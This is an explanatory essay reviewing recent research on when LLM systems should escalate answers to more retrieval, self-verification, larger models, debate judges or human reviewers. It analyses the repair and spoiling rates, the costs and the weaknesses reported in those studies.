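Suppose a small model is 20% likely to be right about an obscure historical date and 60% likely to be right on a long multiplication. A larger model corrects 5% of wrong dates and 90% of wrong multiplications, and never makes a right answer wrong. Checking with the larger model raises the chance of a right answer by 4 percentage points for the date and 36 for the multiplication. A system that checks the most uncertain answers first would check the date before the multiplication.

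This can't happen if Jitkrittum and colleagues' condition for cascades holds. *LEASH* (2026) gives much the same condition for agents that operate computers, that the gain from escalation never falls as uncertainty rises.

### How many errors can more retrieval repair?

Li, Yan and Käfer (2026), in *RASER*, tested whether further retrieval improves answers to questions that need facts from several documents, such as who married the author of *Young Man Luther*. Their system retrieves passages once and answers. They then tried three kinds of retrieval that use more computation on every question and recorded the best result. They counted an answer as clearly improved if its word overlap with the reference answer (F1) rose by at least 0.1.

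| Model | Right at first | Clearly improved | Small or unclear gain | No method helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 31B | 48% | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 119B | 37% | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 38% | 8% | 27% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, more retrieval clearly improved only about three in ten of the answers that weren't already right. This figure is optimistic because it uses the best of three methods, chosen after the results were known.

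The researchers trained a classifier to predict which answers would improve if the system looked up a missing linking fact. It relies mostly on how well the first passages matched the question, and uses no token probabilities. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their question sets, it raised Gemma's F1 from 0.393 to 0.458, while looking up the extra fact every time gave 0.503. Escalating random questions at the same token cost would have given about 0.43, so the classifier helped. With Mistral it reached 0.306, about what random escalation would have given. (The paper's text puts the classifier within 0.026 of constant lookup across all models, but its own results show a gap of 0.091 for Mistral on this set.)

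More retrieval can also make answers worse. On MuSiQue, repeated retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 0.236 to 0.376 but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.488 to 0.455.

### SEVRA: predicting which answers a check will repair

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematics. Its system, SEVRA, uses one model, Qwen3-4B, both to answer and to check, without changing the model's weights. The model first gets up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem. A controller then either accepts the answer or calls the model again.

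The controller's training data came from running the model on 2,000 problems from the MATH training set, trying three kinds of second call on each attempt, and logging the outcomes. The model's first answers were right 78.85% of the time.

| Second call | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and revise the attempt | 13.25% | 2.35% | 89.75% |
| Find the earliest error and recompute | 12.40% | 1.45% | 89.80% |
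| Active verification | 13.70% | 1.20% | 91.35% |

In active verification, the model must check its answer in at least two specific ways, such as substituting it back into the problem, and may change it only if a check fails. This method corrected the most wrong answers and made the fewest right answers wrong, so Dip and colleagues built SEVRA around it.

The controller learns to predict whether verification will turn a wrong answer into a right one. The simplest version is a logistic regression on signals such as the number of tokens in the attempt and whether it reached its limit. Two others are small language models that also take the problem and the attempt as input. The researchers chose each threshold by final accuracy on 400 of the problems, then kept it fixed for the tests. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter controller. Token counts are averages per question, and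 "spoiled" is a share of all answers.

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Spoiled | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, limit 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0 | 93.4% | 1,180 | 0 |
| Verify every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
| SEVRA | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0 |
| First answer, limit 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0 | 94.5% | 1,157 | 0 |

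SEVRA verified 48% of the MATH-500 answers and 3% of the GSM8K answers. It spoiled fewer answers than constant verification. On GSM8K, where constant verification spoiled as many answers as it repaired, SEVRA was also more accurate. But raising the first limit to 8,192 tokens was about as accurate on both sets and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH-500. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the first limit before adding a controller.

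The longer limit does so well because most of the errors came from unfinished attempts. On MATH-500, 227 of the 500 first attempts ran out of tokens, and these accounted for 200 of the 205 errors. Of the 273 attempts that finished, 268 were right.

The controller may therefore be doing little more than detecting those attempts. The reported subgroup results imply that verifying exactly the 227 unfinished attempts would have given 75.7%, almost the same as the logistic regression's 75.9%. Dip and colleagues argue that the controller does more than this, because a rule based on the risk of an incomplete attempt scored only 74.9%. But that rule verified 64% of the answers, many more than had reached the limit.

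The study doesn't compare SEVRA with a threshold on entropy, the margin or any other token score. The other rules it tests use rough estimates of a problem's difficulty and its need for verification. Each verified 91.4% of the MATH-500 answers and scored 74.9%. A much better selection rule wouldn't have gained a lot either, since an oracle that verified the same share of answers as SEVRA reached only 77.7%.

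### The same check on different questions

SEVRA's figures also give the repair rate r and the spoiling rate d from the cost formula for thresholds. The next table shows them for active verification of every answer. The last column shows r/(r + d). If an answer's probability of being right is above this value, a check does more harm than good, even if running it takes no resources.

| Questions | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Break-even probability |
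|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training problems | 65% | 1.5% | 0.98 |
| MATH-500 | 46% | 3.7% | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 19% | 1.3% | 0.93 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8% | 8% | 0.49 |

Verification lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On a question about where a heifer's master lives, for example, the model first chose the right option and then rejected it during verification. Taking a majority vote over five answers raised accuracy to 78.4% but used five times as many tokens as answering once. A developer who reused a threshold of 0.92 from mathematics on these questions would send many answers to a check that was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

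Repeating a harmful check lowers accuracy further. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every answer goes through repair in every round and the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards r/(r + d) wherever it starts. On CommonsenseQA, a second round would lower accuracy to about 69%, and many more rounds would bring it close to 49%. A developer might not notice the decline, because if the verifier's error rates change as the answers change, the share of answers it approves can keep rising while the share that is right falls.

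Their remedy combines several verdicts to estimate the probability that the current answer is right, and stops once that probability reaches the break-even point. It also needs estimates of r and d, which they obtained from at most 300 labelled pairs of answers before and after repair. In a stress test on GSM8K, the system used an average of 0.72 rounds, and its final accuracy was 60.6 points higher than with five compulsory rounds. Much of that difference probably came from avoiding harmful repairs, since in some of their measurements repair turned nearly 94% of right answers into wrong ones.

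Stopping too early can also lower accuracy. *SVR* (2026) trains a model to judge its own answer after each attempt and stop when satisfied. Without the training penalty for confidently approving wrong answers, accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, fell from 83.9% to 72.2%. The model made fewer attempts and stopped at a wrong answer more often.

### Showing the model where it was uncertain

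Token scores can guide the repair as well as trigger it. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, had GPT-4.1 mini revise an answer if any of these conditions held:

- perplexity was above 1.4
- the entropy at any token was above 1.5 nats
- at least three tokens had a probability below 0.5

To revise its first answer, the model received that answer and a report listing the uncertain tokens, their context and their most likely alternatives. For one answer about whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2030, the report listed "likely" at 28%, "unlikely" at 25% and "possible" at 20%. The revised answer acknowledged the uncertainty.

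The loop revised 31% of answers and raised quality from 78.3% to 94.7% of a reasoning model's, at about a third of that model's cost. Leaving the alternatives out of the report lowered quality to 89.8% of the reasoning model's, which suggests that including them helped.

The 16-point gain is in people's ratings of the answers relative to the reasoning model's, not in benchmark accuracy. The researchers selected the questions, which were technical and open-ended. The paper doesn't give the number of questions or raters behind the quality figures, and the appendix that should explain the rating criteria doesn't contain them. The paper also doesn't compare the results with revising a random 31% of answers, so the gain can't be attributed to the trigger.

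The figures are also hard to reconcile. If revising 31.2% of the answers raised the overall average by 16.4 points, those answers improved by about 53 points on average. If no answer can score above 100%, the revised answers averaged at most 47% beforehand and the rest at least 92%. Token scores rarely separate good answers from bad ones that well. The share of answers revised also seems low given the paper's calibration data, in which about 10% of tokens had a probability below 0.4. A 100-token answer would contain about ten such tokens on average, and three are enough to trigger a revision. Nearly every answer of that length should therefore have been revised, unless the low-probability tokens were concentrated in a minority of answers.

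The loop was also not clearly faster than the reasoning model it was meant to replace. The paper lists 6 to 110 seconds per question for the loop and 5 to 12 for the model. The method is easy to try where an interface returns log-probabilities, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

### One judge or a debate

A check can also just accept or reject an answer, and using more computation for that decision can make it much more reliable. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate among five copies of the same model, using 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. The set included one right answer and two or three wrong ones for each problem.

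Each copy in the debate had a different task, such as solving the problem independently or testing boundary cases. Each copy received the others' objections and had to do a new check in every round. The debate lasted up to five rounds, or 25 calls. An answer was accepted only if at least three copies found evidence for it.

The first two rows of the table are averages over three runs. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The last row shows what precision would be if 80% of the proposed answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same.

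| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 52% | 64% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18% | 2% |
| Precision in the test (30% of answers right) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Precision if 80% of answers were right | 92% | 99% |

The single judge's precision looks so poor partly because 70% of the answers in the test were wrong. More generally, debate cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 18% to 2%, but it still rejected 36% of the right ones. If 80 of every 100 answers were right, debate would reject about 49, 29 of them right, and the system would need another way to answer those 49 questions.

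Cheng and colleagues point out that the debate used more compute than the single judge, as well as a different structure. They didn't compare the debate with 25 independent verdicts from the single judge, a test that would show how much the exchange of arguments adds. If a system escalates only a small share of its answers, making 25 calls for each one may be practical with either method.

### When does the check repeat the first model's mistake?

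A check is least useful when it fails for the same reason as the first answer. Dip and colleagues found cases in which Qwen3-4B repeated its wrong derivation when it verified its answer, so the second call left the answer unchanged.

The results differ sharply between attempts that reached the token limit and attempts that finished. On GSM8K, verification raised accuracy on the 38 unfinished attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it on the 1,281 finished ones from 95.7% to 94.6%. The unfinished attempts had mostly failed because they ran out of tokens, and a second call provides more. When the model had completed its reasoning and still got the answer wrong, it had no new information to check the answer with.

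A larger verifier can help. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the accuracy gained per unit of compute by a cascade from Llama 1B to Llama 8B with the gain from switching entirely to the 8B model. When the 1B model verified its own answers by the probability of "yes", the cascade did 4% worse than switching on ARC-Easy and 5% worse on ARC-Challenge, though both differences could be due to chance. When the 8B model verified the answers, the cascade did 118% better on ARC-Easy and 38% better on ARC-Challenge. The larger verifier brought little or no benefit on two sets of medical questions.

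Searching for documents can supply information that both models lack, and a system can search more when its confidence is lower. For instance, a fact-checking system might answer directly when its confidence is high, retrieve a few passages when it is lower, and start a deep search only if the claim remains unclear.

Retrieval corrects an error only if the model uses the retrieved documents rather than its own memory. Li, Yan and Käfer tested this on 200 MuSiQue questions by replacing the right answer in the retrieved passages with a plausible wrong one. GPT-OSS-120B kept the original answer 38% of the time and gave the planted one 41% of the time. Llama 3 8B kept the original answer 9% of the time and gave the planted one 67%.

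Ignoring the passages was right in this test because they were wrong. The same tendency could stop GPT-OSS-120B from correcting a misconception when the passages are right. Llama 3 8B would be easier to correct, but also easier to mislead with a bad document. A developer who uses retrieval as the further check therefore needs to test it both on questions the model confidently gets wrong and on questions for which the search returns false information.

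### Sending the hardest cases to people

Fanconi and van der Schaar's full system uses 100 labelled examples to convert each model's probability of "yes" into a calibrated confidence, and computes how uncertain that estimate is. It sends a question to the large model when confidence in the small model's answer is low, and to a person to settle when the estimate for either model is highly uncertain.

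The uncertainty of the program's estimate is different from the estimated chance that the large model's answer is right. If the program estimates with little uncertainty that the answer is 50% likely to be right, the system accepts it. A threshold on the large model's confidence would send such cases to a person.

In simulations with 1,000 questions from each set, the researchers combined errors, compute and referrals into a single loss, counting each referral as a tenth of an error. The cascade had a lower loss than either model alone on three of the four sets, but not clearly on MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions. The researchers assumed that the person always supplied the right answer, so the results provide no evidence about how well real reviewers would do.

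Reviewers who see only uncertain cases may be less accurate on them than on questions overall, because people may also find those cases hard. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of all questions but only 70% of the escalated ones, and the model was already right on 60% of the escalated ones. Review then raises accuracy on those questions by 10 percentage points, not the 35 that the reviewer's overall accuracy would suggest. The reviewer might also do worse after seeing the model's answer than when working from the question alone.

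Choosing which cases people see is another problem. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), five models had to decide whether to act or escalate at various points in healthcare workflows. Their stated confidence averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions, though for four of the models it still ranked right decisions above wrong ones better than chance (AUROC 0.67 to 0.77). Yet a policy tuned on stated confidence alone left every model's decisions unchanged, so a score can have some ranking ability without identifying any group of decisions worth escalating.

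An organisation can measure its reviewers' repair and spoiling rates by giving them escalated cases for which it already knows the answers. It can also mix an unmarked random sample of accepted answers into their queue. It could then see whether reviewers do worse on the uncertain cases than on the accepted ones, and the reviewers might catch some confident errors in the sample.
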